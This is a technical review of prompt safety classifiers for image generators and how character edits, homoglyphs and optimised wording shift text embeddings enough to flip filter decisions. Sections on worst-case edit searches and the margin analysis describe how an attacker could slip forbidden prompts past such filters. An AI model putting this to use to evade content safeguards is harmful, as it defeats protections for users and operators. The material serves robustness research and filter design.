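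*InGuard* compares this classifier with two that have their own encoders, mE5 and multilingual BERT. For each classifier, the table shows the share of 10,000 test prompts it assigned to the right level and the share of benign prompts it flagged (false alarms).

| Classifier | Added parameters | Sexual content | Gore | Characters | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mE5, separate encoder | 282.0 million | 90.67% | 93.65% | 97.19% | 8.01% |
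| Multilingual BERT, separate encoder | 181.8 million | 89.15% | 92.63% | 96.12% | 13.08% |
| InGuard on Z-Image-Turbo | 5.8 million | 93.01% | 95.20% | 98.15% | 6.56% |
| InGuard on Qwen-Image-2512 | 6.8 million | 93.19% | 95.51% | 98.23% | 4.97% |
| InGuard on HunyuanImage-2.1 | 6.8 million | 93.61% | 95.58% | 98.38% | 4.94% |
| InGuard on FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base | 15.8 million | 93.76% | 95.83% | 98.76% | 4.94% |
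| InGuard on InternVL-U | 7.4 million | 93.21% | 95.52% | 98.23% | 3.80% |

InGuard had the better result in every column. For sexual content, it made a quarter to a third fewer errors than mE5. InGuard is also smaller, but entirely because it uses an encoder that the generator already runs. Of mE5's 282 million parameters, 278 million belong to its encoder and only about 4 million to its head, which is smaller than any of InGuard's. The developers kept mE5's encoder frozen, and fine-tuning it on the task might have narrowed the gap in accuracy.

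The same team built the classifier, its training data and the benchmark. They used a vision-language model to write prompts describing real pictures, in English and Chinese, and a language model to add the cartoon characters. The benign prompts include hard cases such as "a round blue robot animal without ears", which describes a lookalike of the protected character Doraemon. This makes the false-alarm test harder than one based on ordinary captions. Prompts based on the same picture never appear in both the training and test data.

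Still, both sets come from one pipeline, and one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, labelled them. The team checked about 1,000 labelled images by hand and found over 98% of the labels correct, but the table's accuracy figures depend on prompt labels. Most of the generators' encoders also come from the Qwen family, so if related models treat borderline wording the same way, the InGuard heads would have an advantage over mE5 unrelated to safety.

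*InGuard* reports no test with misspelled or character-edited prompts and leaves robustness to adversarial rewriting to future work. The high accuracy has therefore been shown only for fluent, correctly spelled prompts. Averaging the token vectors might reduce the effect of an edit that changes only one of them, but in a long prompt it also reduces the effect of the one word that makes the prompt unsafe. An edit early in the prompt can also change the vectors of all later tokens, and averaging would then help less.

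### Reasons for using the generator's own embedding

The clearest advantage of reusing the generator's embedding is that it takes little extra computation, and the InGuard figures support this. They also give some support to the developers' view that larger encoders are more accurate. Among the five generators, the one with the Qwen3-8B encoder had slightly better accuracy on all three risks than the one with Qwen3-4B. That is a reason to use a large encoder, but not necessarily the generator's own. A separate copy of Qwen3-8B might classify prompts just as well, though it would take much more computation.

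Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind InGuard, give a reason that depends on sharing the encoder. Like Liu and colleagues, they argue that a separate classifier can misjudge what the generator will draw, especially in borderline cases. Suppose a policy bans pictures of birds and a user asks for "a crane over the harbour". A separate filter might correctly interpret the crane as a machine and allow the prompt, while the generator's encoder gives the prompt an embedding close to that of a bird.

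Figures in InGuard's appendix provide little support for this argument. The team generated an image for every test prompt. Among the prompts for which the unguarded generator produced a safe image, InGuard's prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47%. The mE5 classifier had nearly the same rate on each generator. InGuard was better by at most 1.7 percentage points, and it was slightly worse on Z-Image-Turbo. Using the generator's embedding therefore gave the classifier almost no advantage in predicting which prompts would produce safe images.

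The comparison is somewhat biased against the argument because the team trained both classifiers on labels for prompts, not for the pictures a particular generator produced. Each prompt also produced only one picture, and a different random seed might have given an unsafe one. The labelling rules are stricter for prompts than for pictures, so some suggestive content counts as risky in a prompt but safe in a picture. A direct test would train classifier heads on labels for each generator's own pictures and compare the generator's encoder with an unrelated one of the same size.

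AEIOU takes its input from further inside the encoder. Wang and colleagues plotted the pooled embeddings of about 25,000 benign and 7,000 unsafe prompts and found that the two groups overlapped considerably. They attribute this to each layer mixing the outputs of its attention heads. Some individual heads separated the two groups much more clearly, and different heads responded to violence, hate and sexual content.

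For head h in layer l, AEIOU calculates the head's contribution to the end-of-text position:

c = Σ αᵢ W zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the vector of token i before the layer, αᵢ is the attention weight from that token to the end-of-text token, and W is the head's matrix. From example prompts, AEIOU finds a direction u for each head along which unsafe prompts score high and benign ones low. It then scores a new prompt as u · c for each head and combines the scores. Wang and colleagues report over 95% accuracy on all their datasets and at least ten times the speed of competing tools.

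This method needs access to the encoder's internal values, which a server that returns only the final embedding does not provide. It also weakens the link between the classifier and the generator, because the image network never receives those values. A head may respond to something that later layers remove, so AEIOU could block a prompt that would have produced a harmless picture. An edit may also change the final embedding more than the internal values, or the reverse, so robustness tests on one do not replace tests on the other.

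### Whether unsafe prompts have a similar geometry in other encoders

Published plots seem inconsistent on whether CLIP separates safe from unsafe prompts. Liu and colleagues found the two mixed together, as did Wang and colleagues, but Qi and colleagues found distinct clusters. Part of the difference probably comes from the data. Liu and colleagues plotted pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the unsafe concept, whereas Qi and colleagues took their safe and unsafe prompts from separate collections with different styles. Such plots also reduce 768 dimensions to two or three, which can hide a boundary between the groups.

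Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, computed pooled CLIP embeddings for 30 words or short phrases in each of seven unsafe categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm. They then trained a linear classifier, the simplest kind of head, to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones such as "river" and "kitchen table". It detected 94.5% of the unsafe terms held back for testing and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the ordinary terms. But it also flagged 27.0% of allowed terms from areas such as combat sports, emergency medicine and military history.

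The pooled embedding contains the information needed for a safety decision, but many harmless terms have embeddings on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary or close to it. A modest embedding shift could make the classifier block terms that are just inside the safe side. An audit that uses only everyday captions would miss these terms.

Park and colleagues also tested whether unsafe content has a common direction in the embedding space. For each category, they found the k directions that best describe its terms, and measured how far two categories' directions overlap:

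overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

The columns of U and V are the two sets of directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Identical sets score 1, and random sets score about 0.01 at the sizes used. Pairs of unsafe categories, such as violence and hate, averaged 0.028. This is close to the 0.021 for unrelated benign categories, such as food and furniture, and well below the 0.076 for groups of dog breeds.

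The 210 unsafe terms also spread over many directions. Their combined effective rank, an estimate of how many directions a set of vectors uses, was about 187. A list of known unsafe terms therefore covers new ones only partly. When Park and colleagues calculated the shared directions from six of the seven categories, those directions captured much less of the seventh category than of the other six. Latent Guard partly avoids this problem because the operator names each new concept, while SafeGuider and InGuard depend on the categories in their training data. InGuard's three separate outputs fit these findings better than a single "unsafe" score would.

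These figures are for the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Park and colleagues repeated their diagnostics on T5 and on OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, the larger of SDXL's two encoders. In one test, they removed the shared unsafe directions from each embedding and checked whether its nearest neighbours stayed the same. In all three encoders, the neighbours of unsafe terms changed the most, and those of benign terms changed less. T5 kept fewer of the original neighbours than CLIP did.

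The evidence suggests a similar pattern in the three encoders, but not a common set of coordinates. Park and colleagues analysed each space separately and did not test whether a direction found in one has a counterpart in another. A developer may therefore be able to reuse a list of concepts or training prompts with a new encoder, but not the trained head. When Park and colleagues moved their own safeguard to newer generators, they reused their word pairs and encoded them again with each generator's encoder. The safeguard reduced unsafe output on all four generators they tried, but it also alters the image network's steps, so it is unclear how much the text geometry contributed. Their geometric analysis doesn't cover Mistral or the Qwen encoders that InGuard uses.

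## How a changed character moves the embedding

Most text encoders receive token numbers instead of letters, so a typo can affect the embedding only by changing the tokens. One wrong letter may replace a word's usual token with two or three unrelated ones. The encoder's attention layers then carry the difference to other positions, including the end-of-text position from which CLIP takes its pooled embedding.

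When a search program looks for the most damaging single-character edit to a photo caption, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the original and edited captions falls to 0.56 on average. Researchers have measured this effect in some detail for CLIP, but there is much less evidence for T5 and the language models that newer generators use as text encoders.

### From one letter to different tokens

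A subword tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of whole words and word fragments. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, give the example of "a red cube", which becomes "a", "red", "cu" and "be". Subword tokenizers often split even correctly spelled words. T5's tokenizer splits about 32% of the words in a sample of 30,000 COCO photo captions.

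Many tokenizers, including CLIP's, build their tokens by merging. The program starts from the smallest units and joins neighbouring pieces according to an ordered list of rules, which its developers derived from how often pieces occur together. Suppose a toy tokenizer has three rules, applied in this order:

1. c + u → cu
2. b + e → be
3. cu + b → cub

The tokenizer splits the word "cube" into "cu" and "be". If a user types "cvbe", the rule that joins "c" and "u" no longer applies, and the tokens are "c", "v" and "be". Changing one letter replaces one token with two. If the user types "cubbe", the tokens are "cub" and "be", and the first is now the word for a young bear.

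The encoder then looks up a vector for each token in a table. The table doesn't link tokens by spelling, so the vector for "cu" may be no more similar to the vector for "c" than to the one for "umbrella". Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* that character edits make the tokenizer process several unrelated embeddings in place of the original.

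An encoder can still recover the intended word if its training text contained the misspelling often enough. It learned from examples that "cu" followed by "be" means a cube, and it would have to learn the same about "c", "v" and "be". It is therefore more likely to recover the word from a common misspelling than from a rare one.

An experiment by Spingarn and colleagues shows that generators depend on this joining of fragments. They averaged each token's embeddings over many unrelated sentences, which removed the influence of the surrounding prompt. They then gave the averages to the image network and had a vision-language model compare the resulting pictures with normal ones. In most tests, the picture made from averages was at least as good as the normal one in 40% to 50% of cases.

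They then averaged the fragments of a split word only over sentences that contained that word, so "cu" kept the meaning it has in "cube". The share rose above 50% for most models and prompt sets. If the encoder did not join fragments into words, the image network could not distinguish "housework" from "workhouse", since both consist of the tokens "house" and "work". A typo disrupts this joining because it produces a sequence of fragments that the encoder has not learned to join.

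### Bytes and characters as input

A model can avoid the change in segmentation by processing text one byte at a time, as ByT5 does, or one character at a time. Both designs split "cube" into the same four units, because UTF-8 stores each unaccented Latin letter as one byte. They differ for other scripts, such as Greek, where a letter is one character but two bytes.

The term "byte-level" can mislead an auditor. CLIP's tokenizer also starts from bytes, but it merges them into subwords, so a typo can still change how a word is split.

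A small change in the input can cause a large change in the embedding. "Cube" and "cute" differ by a single byte, but the encoder has to give them different embeddings because they mean different things. It must respond strongly to some one-byte changes and weakly to others, and it can only learn which from its training. Byte-level input removes one cause of instability, but an operator would still have to measure how stable the embeddings are. Using bytes also makes the input longer, which increases the computation per prompt.

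### How the change spreads

In CLIP's text encoder, information flows only forward, so an edit cannot affect the vectors before it. If a user misspells "puppy" in "A picture of a puppy.", the vectors for the start marker and the first four words stay the same. The other 72 of the 77 vectors, most of them padding, can change. In T5, attention runs in both directions, so the vectors of earlier words can change as well.

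When a typo adds a token, the vectors for later words change partly because each word moves one place along and CLIP adds a different position vector to it. The encoder's output still contains this position information. Spingarn and colleagues tried to predict the positions of 230,000 caption tokens from their embeddings alone, and got the exact position for most tokens in all three encoders they tested.

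Attention also spreads the error to later positions. Suppose a later position gives the misspelled word a weight of 0.3, and the misspelling changes that word's contribution from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the weight stays the same, the later position's vector changes by 0.3 × (−1, 1) = (−0.3, 0.3). The weight may change too, since it depends on the word's own vector. This repeats in every layer, so a position can receive the error both directly from the misspelled word and through other positions already affected by it.

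The end-of-text position combines all of these changes. A typo in "puppy" will probably move the pooled embedding further than a typo in "of", because a summary of the caption depends more on the noun.

### Random edits and worst-case edits

Most typos do little damage, but a few do a great deal. In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) measured this gap in an early experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They had ChatGPT write 20 simple prompts, added five characters to each as an extra word, and generated 10 images per prompt. In one condition they chose the characters at random. In others, they used a search program to find characters that would minimise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and extended prompts. The search was "query-free" because it ran only the text encoder, not the image network.

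Zhuang and colleagues scored each image by its CLIP similarity to the original prompt. The average score was 0.277 for unedited prompts, 0.271 with random characters and 0.203 with the strongest search. The strongest search thus lowered the average about 12 times as much as random characters did. The drop from random characters was small compared with the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.02.

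Two weaker searches gave 0.255 and 0.226. The weakest search found less than a third of the drop that the strongest found, so a good result in such a test may reflect a poor search rather than a robust encoder.

One prompt asked for a black bicycle against a brick wall. Adding a plain letter E to the end left the score almost unchanged, at 0.297 compared with 0.293, while the characters from the search lowered it to 0.217 and changed the subject of the picture. CLIP's text encoder only passes information forward, so the added characters could not alter the vector for "bicycle" or any other original word. They must have changed the picture through their own vectors and those of the end marker and padding, which the image network evidently uses. An edit can therefore do harm without changing the word that names the object.

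The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It covers 20 prompts and one old generator, and it tests an added word rather than a misspelling. The word and the space before it amount to six character edits, so the scores are weak evidence of what one or two edits can do.

*ProTIP* (2024) separates worst-case robustness from probabilistic robustness, which concerns random changes to the prompt, such as the mistakes people make when typing.

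### Which edits make a fair test

An unrestricted search for character edits often changes what a text means. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran one on photo captions, it turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas". A generator that draws a beer when the caption says "beer" is correct, and training the encoder to ignore the edit would teach it to confuse the two words. The same problem applies to safety classifiers, whose decisions should change when an edit turns a forbidden word into an innocent one.

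The rule against new English words comes from earlier work by other researchers. The program counts the English words in the text before and after each edit, and accepts the edit only if the count falls. It rejects changing "bear" to "beer", which leaves the count the same, but accepts changing "bear" to "bxar", which lowers the count by one. Once a word is no longer English, a second change to it usually cannot lower the count again, so the rule also tends to spread edits over several words.

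The rule against producing real words depends on its dictionary, which lacked "grads" and "smurf". The search could therefore still turn "grass" into "grads" and "surf board" into "smurf board". The rule also excludes some mistakes that people really make, such as typing "form" for "from". Because it checks only whether a word exists, it allows misspellings that a reader might not be able to work out. Most people would recognise "elephxnt", but "cxt" might mean "cat", "cot" or "cut".

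Some other researchers allow a character to be replaced only by one on a neighbouring key. Others protect the first and last letters of each word, leave short words alone, or forbid a second change to the same word. These restrictions make the edits more like ordinary typos, but they also exclude edits that an attacker could use. Swapping whole tokens is harder to control. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested only character changes because, in a study they cite, 56.5% of token swaps altered the meaning of the sentence.

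Gao and colleagues tried to stay close to everyday errors by allowing only typos, similar-looking characters and similar-sounding spellings, but their example edits to "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky" are uneven. One changes "red" to "read", which is another word. Another puts "sky" in capitals, which makes no difference to CLIP because its tokenizer lower-cases all text. A third swaps two letters to give "rde", a single typing slip that counts as two edits under Levenshtein distance.

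### Error rates of unmodified CLIP

Abad Rocamora and colleagues give the most detailed figures, having measured several original CLIP models before retraining them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14, the smallest of the three models they compared across tasks.

The AG-News test used one picture for each of four topics and assigned each article to the topic whose picture had the embedding most similar to the article's. One edit per article cut accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7%, and four edits cut it to nearly zero. Accuracy could fall below the 25% expected from guessing because the search picks an edit that causes an error whenever it can find one.

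Review classification was even more fragile. Each review was compared with two pictures, one for positive reviews and one for negative, and a single edit lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 21.0% on Yelp and from 71.2% to 6.8% on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. CLIP was trained to match captions with photographs, so its embeddings probably capture only weakly whether a review is favourable. A review's similarities to the two pictures would then often be close, and a small shift in its embedding could reverse their order.

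How a test represents its categories also affects accuracy. When the team replaced the four news pictures with short phrases such as "World News", accuracy on unedited articles dropped to 54.8%, and one edit lowered it to 17.9%. The text encoder was the same in both tests, so the error rate depends on the classifier as well as the encoder.

The retrieval test is closer to CLIP's original purpose. The team used 1,000 COCO captions as queries and checked how often the matching photograph ranked first. The search program edited each query to make its embedding more similar to that of an unrelated sentence, such as "This is an image of a pyramid". The results are averages over three such sentences. Unlike the news test, this one applied the rule against new English words. The matching photograph ranked first for 49.1% of the unedited queries, 37.3% after one edit and 30.7% after two. The corresponding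 figures for ranking in the top five were 73.8%, 62.7% and 52.8%.

The retrieval figures are better evidence of fragility than the news figures, because fewer of the failures can come from a real change of meaning. They may still understate the worst case, because the search was for changes that moved the query towards a particular unrelated sentence. Searching only for changes that displaced the correct photograph might have succeeded more often.

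A larger model did not solve the problem. OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 ranked the right photograph first for 60.6% of unedited queries but only 37.5% after two edits. This relative drop of about 38% was similar to the smaller CLIP model's.

The team also measured how the edits shifted the embedding and affected the generated pictures. The search minimised the cosine similarity between the pooled embeddings of the original and edited COCO captions, again without creating new English words. The picture score is the CLIP similarity between the generated picture and the original caption. The table gives all values multiplied by 100. The embedding similarity for SDXL combines its two encoders.

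| Edits | Embedding similarity, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Picture score, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Embedding similarity, SDXL | Picture score, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 31.5 | 100 | 31.9 |
| 1 | 55.9 | 27.5 | 67.7 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 33.2 | 23.0 | 47.6 | 24.7 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 34.2 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 17.4 | 25.9 | 19.1 |

The first edit changes the embedding the most. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first edit lowers the similarity by 44 points, the second by 23, the third by 13 and the fourth by 8. The picture score falls more evenly, by about 4 points for each of the first three edits.

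SDXL's embeddings moved less, possibly because the same edit had to disturb two encoders at once, and the worst edit for one is not always the worst for the other. A classifier attached to only one of SDXL's encoders would not necessarily get the same benefit.

Stable Diffusion 1.5's image network uses the per-token vectors, not the pooled embedding, but edits chosen to move the pooled embedding also changed the pictures. The two forms of the embedding therefore tend to move together under the worst edits. This is an average over many captions and may not hold for a particular prompt.

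### Look-alike letters

The Latin A, the Greek A and the Cyrillic A look the same in most fonts, but Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, lists them as U+0041, U+0391 and U+0410. Characters that look alike in this way are called homoglyphs. Replacing one with another is a single edit that changes the tokens the encoder receives but not how the text looks to the user.

A typo tends to produce fragments with no clear meaning, whereas a homoglyph from another script can add a meaning of its own. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) asked DALL-E 2, an earlier OpenAI image generator, for "A city in bright sunshine". When they replaced the first letter with the Greek A, the pictures showed traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four looked like Athens. When they used the Scandinavian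 letter Å, which is visibly different, the cities stood by the water. They changed only the article, so the effect did not depend on damaging the word "city".

Struppek and colleagues traced this behaviour to the text encoder. They found that CLIP places characters from different scripts in separate regions of its embedding space. They subtracted the embeddings of Latin characters from those of Korean or Arabic ones and added the difference to the embedding of an English prompt. The pictures changed in the same way, although the prompt contained only Latin letters. This is stronger evidence than a plot of the embeddings because the team changed only the embedding and kept everything else the same.

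They also tested whether CLIP associates each script with a culture. For a word w and two sets of characters A and B, such as Latin and Greek letters, they calculated

association(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

They then averaged this value over the words connected with each culture and divided the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation across all the words. A result of 0 means no association. For Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic and Korean characters, CLIP scored between 1.61 and 1.86, and for characters from African alphabets it scored 1.07. All five results were statistically significant. A multilingual version of CLIP, trained on about a hundred languages, scored between −0.46 and 0.40, and none of its results was significant.

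Training on many languages may therefore remove the cultural association, but the test does not show that it makes the embeddings stable. A look-alike letter could still split a word into unfamiliar tokens and move the embedding in a direction unrelated to culture. An operator who switched to a multilingual encoder for this reason would need to measure the embedding shift separately.

The image-generating part of the system also has some influence on how a changed character affects the output. The letter ọ occurs in both Vietnamese and several African languages. DALL-E 2 produced Vietnamese features in response to it, while Stable Diffusion produced African ones, though both used CLIP text encoders.

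A search that tries only the 26 English letters and the space will never produce look-alike letters, so an audit can easily omit them by accident. Yet they preserve meaning better than most typos, because a human reader sees the original word.

### Newer text encoders

There is little evidence on current generators. CLIP's error rates still matter for some of them, since Stable Diffusion 3 uses two CLIP encoders alongside T5, and FLUX.1 uses CLIP's pooled embedding. FLUX.2 uses only a language model to encode text, so the CLIP measurements do not apply to it.

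Misspellings still seem to be a problem for image generators. Spingarn and colleagues left the misspelling and rare-word categories of DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts, out of their experiments because Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 often failed on them even with normal embeddings. They report no failure rates for these categories, and the failures could come from either the image network or the encoder.

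*Imag-Eval* (2026) compares how accurately generators write text inside a picture with and without typos in the prompt. Typos made the written text considerably less accurate at most difficulty levels. In 30% of the failures that the team examined, the generator misspelled the word differently from the prompt. These results reveal little about how far the embedding of "pupppy" lies from that of "puppy", because copying a misspelled word letter by letter is a different task from recognising what it means.

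By contrast, the broadest comparison found little change in picture scores. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tested eight generators with a mixture of prompt changes intended to preserve meaning. The average score fell only from 33.44 to 32.58 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 32.05 to 32.00 for FLUX 1.1 Pro, and it rose slightly for DALL-E 3.

The same comparison gives each generator a robustness score, defined as 100% minus the relative change in the picture score in either direction. FLUX 1.1 Pro received 94.73%, although its two averages differ by less than 0.2%. The robustness score was therefore presumably calculated for each prompt separately, and gains on some prompts cancelled losses on others. If so, the picture score for a typical prompt changed by about 5%, part of which may be ordinary variation between pictures. More importantly, nobody searched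 for the worst change, and the experiment with random characters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows that an encoder's weaknesses can look harmless without such a search.

Newer image networks may also use the embedding differently. Spingarn and colleagues gave several generators embeddings that kept each word's meaning and position but no other information about the prompt. For most combinations of newer model and prompt set, at least 65% of the pictures were as good as normal ones or better. The share was 4% for SDXL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The newer models use a transformer as the image network, while these two older ones use a design called a U-Net. With the same T5 encoder, the share was 68% for the transformer and 26% for the U-Net, so the choice of encoder does not explain the whole difference.

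If newer image networks depend mainly on individual words and their order, a typo may spoil the object the misspelled word names and leave the rest of the picture largely intact. A classifier head that uses one pooled vector for the whole prompt would still receive the error mixed in with the rest of the prompt. The same typo could then affect the classifier's score more than the picture, or less if the misspelled word contributes little to the pooled vector.

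## When an embedding shift changes the safety decision

A typo can move a prompt's embedding a long way without changing the classifier's decision, because a classifier head responds only to movement in certain directions. The decision changes when the shift in those directions exceeds the prompt's distance from the decision boundary. The change is harmful only if the generator still draws the forbidden content. Researchers have tested both conditions at once, using prompts optimised to evade a filter, but they did not limit the changes to one or two characters.

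### The margin condition for a linear head

The simplest classifier head multiplies each number in the embedding e by a weight and adds up the results:

s(e) = w · e + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose the head blocks a prompt when its score s(e) is above a threshold t. The margin m is the gap |s(e) − t|. If an edit moves the embedding from e to e + d, the new score is

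s(e + d) = s(e) + w · d = s(e) + ‖w‖ ‖d‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the shift and the weight vector. A shift at right angles to w has no effect on the score, however long it is. The decision changes only if the part of the shift along w points towards the threshold and is longer than m / ‖w‖. If the whole shift is shorter than that, no edit that causes it can change the decision.

In an invented example, the weight vector has length 4 and a prompt has a margin of 1.2, so an embedding shift smaller than 1.2 / 4 = 0.3 cannot change the decision. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two embeddings is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity, so a distance of 0.3 corresponds to a similarity of 1 − 0.09 / 2 = 0.955. Any edit that keeps the similarity above 0.955 therefore leaves the decision unchanged.

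The worst single-character edits to photo captions lowered CLIP's cosine similarity to 0.56 on average, a distance of about 0.94 for vectors of length 1. That is three times the safe distance in the example, so the guarantee no longer applies. But to change the decision, about a third of the shift would have to lie along w. A shift in a random direction in 768 dimensions typically has only about 4% of its length along any given vector, so it would almost never change the decision.

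Typos do not move embeddings in random directions, though. If a misspelling removes information about the volcano from the embedding of "a volcano above a quiet village", and the head is trained to detect volcanoes, much of the shift may lie along w. The size of an embedding shift is therefore a poor guide to whether the decision will change. An auditor who has the head's weights can calculate w · d directly.

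Raw margins from two heads are not comparable, because doubling a head's weights, constant and threshold doubles every margin but leaves the safe distance unchanged. The cosine similarity needed to stay within the safe distance also depends on the length of the embeddings. If they had length 10 instead of 1, the same safe distance of 0.3 would require a cosine similarity above 0.9995.

Wang and colleagues' AEIOU score is linear because it averages the contributions of the encoder's attention heads, each measured along a direction of length 1. Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. If a prompt had a margin of 0.2, an edit that affected only 12 heads would have to move them by an average of 2.4 along their directions to change the decision, while an edit that affected all 144 would have to move them by an average of only 0.2.

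### Heads with several layers

A head with several layers responds more strongly in some parts of the embedding space than in others. Its Lipschitz constant K, the most that its score g can change per unit of change in the embedding, takes the place of ‖w‖:

|g(e + d) − g(e)| ≤ K ‖d‖

A shift shorter than m / K cannot change the decision. For a linear head, K equals ‖w‖.

Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can lengthen a vector gives an upper bound on K. The usual step between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases a distance. If three layers can lengthen a vector by factors of at most 2, 1.5 and 2, K is at most 6, so with a margin of 1.2, shifts below 0.2 cannot change the decision. The true safe distance is usually larger, because the shift that one layer lengthens most is rarely the one that the next layer lengthens most.

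SafeGuider's recogniser is a three-layer network of this type, but it outputs a probability, which is an awkward scale for margins because 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same. Their log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are 4.6 and 6.9, and the threshold of 0.5 becomes 0. An auditor should measure the margin in log-odds and use a Lipschitz constant for the same scale.

Latent Guard blocks a prompt if its distance to any concept on its list falls below a threshold. Each concept has a separate margin, so an allowed prompt's risk of a false alarm depends on the closest concept. To release a blocked prompt, an edit has to raise the distance to every matching concept above the threshold, so a prompt that matches both "volcano" and "lava" is harder to release than one that matches only "volcano". A longer list makes such overlaps more likely, but it also adds concepts that a harmless prompt could match by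 mistake.

### Wrong decisions and harmful ones

Suppose a policy bans pictures of volcanoes and someone edits a prompt that asks for one. The table shows the four possible outcomes. When the classifier blocks the prompt, the columns describe what the generator would have drawn.

| | Generator still draws a volcano | Generator draws something else |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier still blocks the prompt | The filter works as intended | The block was unnecessary, but causes little harm |
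| Classifier now allows the prompt | A forbidden picture reaches the user | The user gets an odd picture |

Only the lower left outcome breaks the policy in the intended way. The odd picture on the lower right could also break it if the edited prompt happens to produce other forbidden content.

An edit can make the classifier block a permitted prompt, such as "a windmill above a quiet village". The user then loses a legitimate picture, whether or not the generator would have drawn a windmill. A test that counts only forbidden pictures would miss this error.

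### Why sharing links the two failures

When the classifier and generator use the same embedding, an edit that hides a volcano from the classifier, such as misspelling "volcano" in the prompt, tends to remove it from the picture too. A separate filter doesn't offer this protection, because its own encoder may misread the misspelled word while the generator's encoder recovers it correctly.

The rate of harmful outcomes among edited forbidden prompts is

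P(harm) = P(allowed) × P(still drawn | allowed)

Sharing an encoder should make the generator less likely to draw the forbidden content when an edited prompt gets past the filter. But it may let more edited prompts through, because an attacker can search a public encoder for edits that cause large shifts. As an invented example, suppose a separate filter allows 4% of edited prompts and the generator still draws the forbidden content for 70% of those, for a harmful share of 2.8%. If a shared-encoder filter allowed 10% and the content survived in 20% of those, the harmful share would be only 2.0%, even though the filter made more wrong decisions. Counting changed decisions is therefore not enough to decide whether to share an encoder.

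Success rates matter less against a persistent attacker, who needs only one successful edit per prompt. The relevant measure against such an attacker is how many prompts have at least one edit that evades the classifier and keeps the forbidden content. Sharing an encoder helps only if it eliminates all such edits for a prompt or makes them very hard to find.

The link is weaker when the classifier reads a pooled embedding and the image network reads the per-token vectors. In CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and those before it, so a typo in "village" doesn't change the vector for the earlier word "volcano". The typo can still change the end-of-text vector that SafeGuider reads, so a classifier could change its decision while the image network still receives the same vector for "volcano". Tests should therefore include typos anywhere in the prompt, not just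 in the forbidden word. InGuard averages the token vectors and Latent Guard attends to all of them, so the unchanged vector still affects what both classifiers read, though other tokens may outweigh it.

Qi and colleagues tested an extreme version of this mismatch by replacing an unsafe prompt's end-of-text vector with one from a benign prompt. SafeGuider allowed the result. They argue that no real prompt would produce such a combination, because the encoder computes the vectors together. That probably rules out an exact swap, but an edit to the prompt's text would only have to move the end-of-text vector to the allowed side of SafeGuider's decision boundary.

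If the generator's and classifier's copies of the encoder are fine-tuned separately, they can interpret the same prompt differently. For example, the generator's copy may recover the meaning of a misspelled word when the classifier's copy does not. This mismatch does not affect a classifier that judges the finished image, because it never receives the prompt.

Gaps in the head's training data cause a subtler failure. If developers train a head only on correctly spelled prompts, a typo may move an embedding into a region with no training examples, where the head's score is largely arbitrary. The image network may still recover some of the meaning from the same embedding, because it was trained on a much larger set of captions that probably included misspellings.

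### Shifts towards a forbidden concept and away from it

In Latent Guard's adversarial test, Liu and colleagues replaced the concept in each unsafe prompt with other text that a program had optimised to keep the whole prompt's embedding close to the original. This changed the wording a lot, whereas a damaging typo changes it only a little but moves the embedding away from the concept.

Latent Guard classified 82.9% of the prompts correctly in this test for concepts from its training and 81.9% for new ones, with AUCs of 0.908 and 0.915. Its accuracy on prompts that named the concepts had been 86.8% and 86.7%. Both tests used the same safe prompts and the same threshold, so the drop came entirely from unsafe prompts. The optimised text reduced Latent Guard's detection rate for unsafe prompts by about 8 percentage points for training concepts and 10 for new ones.

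The generator's encoder alone was not enough. Comparing CLIP embeddings directly, with no trained head, classified only 50.4% and 53.3% of the prompts correctly, which is close to guessing. Replacing Latent Guard's cross-attention with a simpler layer lowered the AUC for training concepts from 0.908 to 0.818, a much larger drop than for synonyms.

The language model that Liu and colleagues tested does not use the generator's encoder, yet it was more accurate on the optimised prompts (86.7% and 86.2%) than on prompts that named training concepts (74.7%). It must therefore have detected about 24 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts after the optimisation. It may have reacted more to the strange wording than to the concept, which would be little help with an ordinary typo.

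Liu and colleagues also generated pictures from these prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Automatic detectors flagged 22.1% of the pictures from optimised prompts and 23.2% of those from the originals. Preserving the embedding therefore seems to preserve the picture too, as the argument for sharing assumes. The low rates also show that "unsafe" prompts in such a test often produce pictures that the detectors do not flag.

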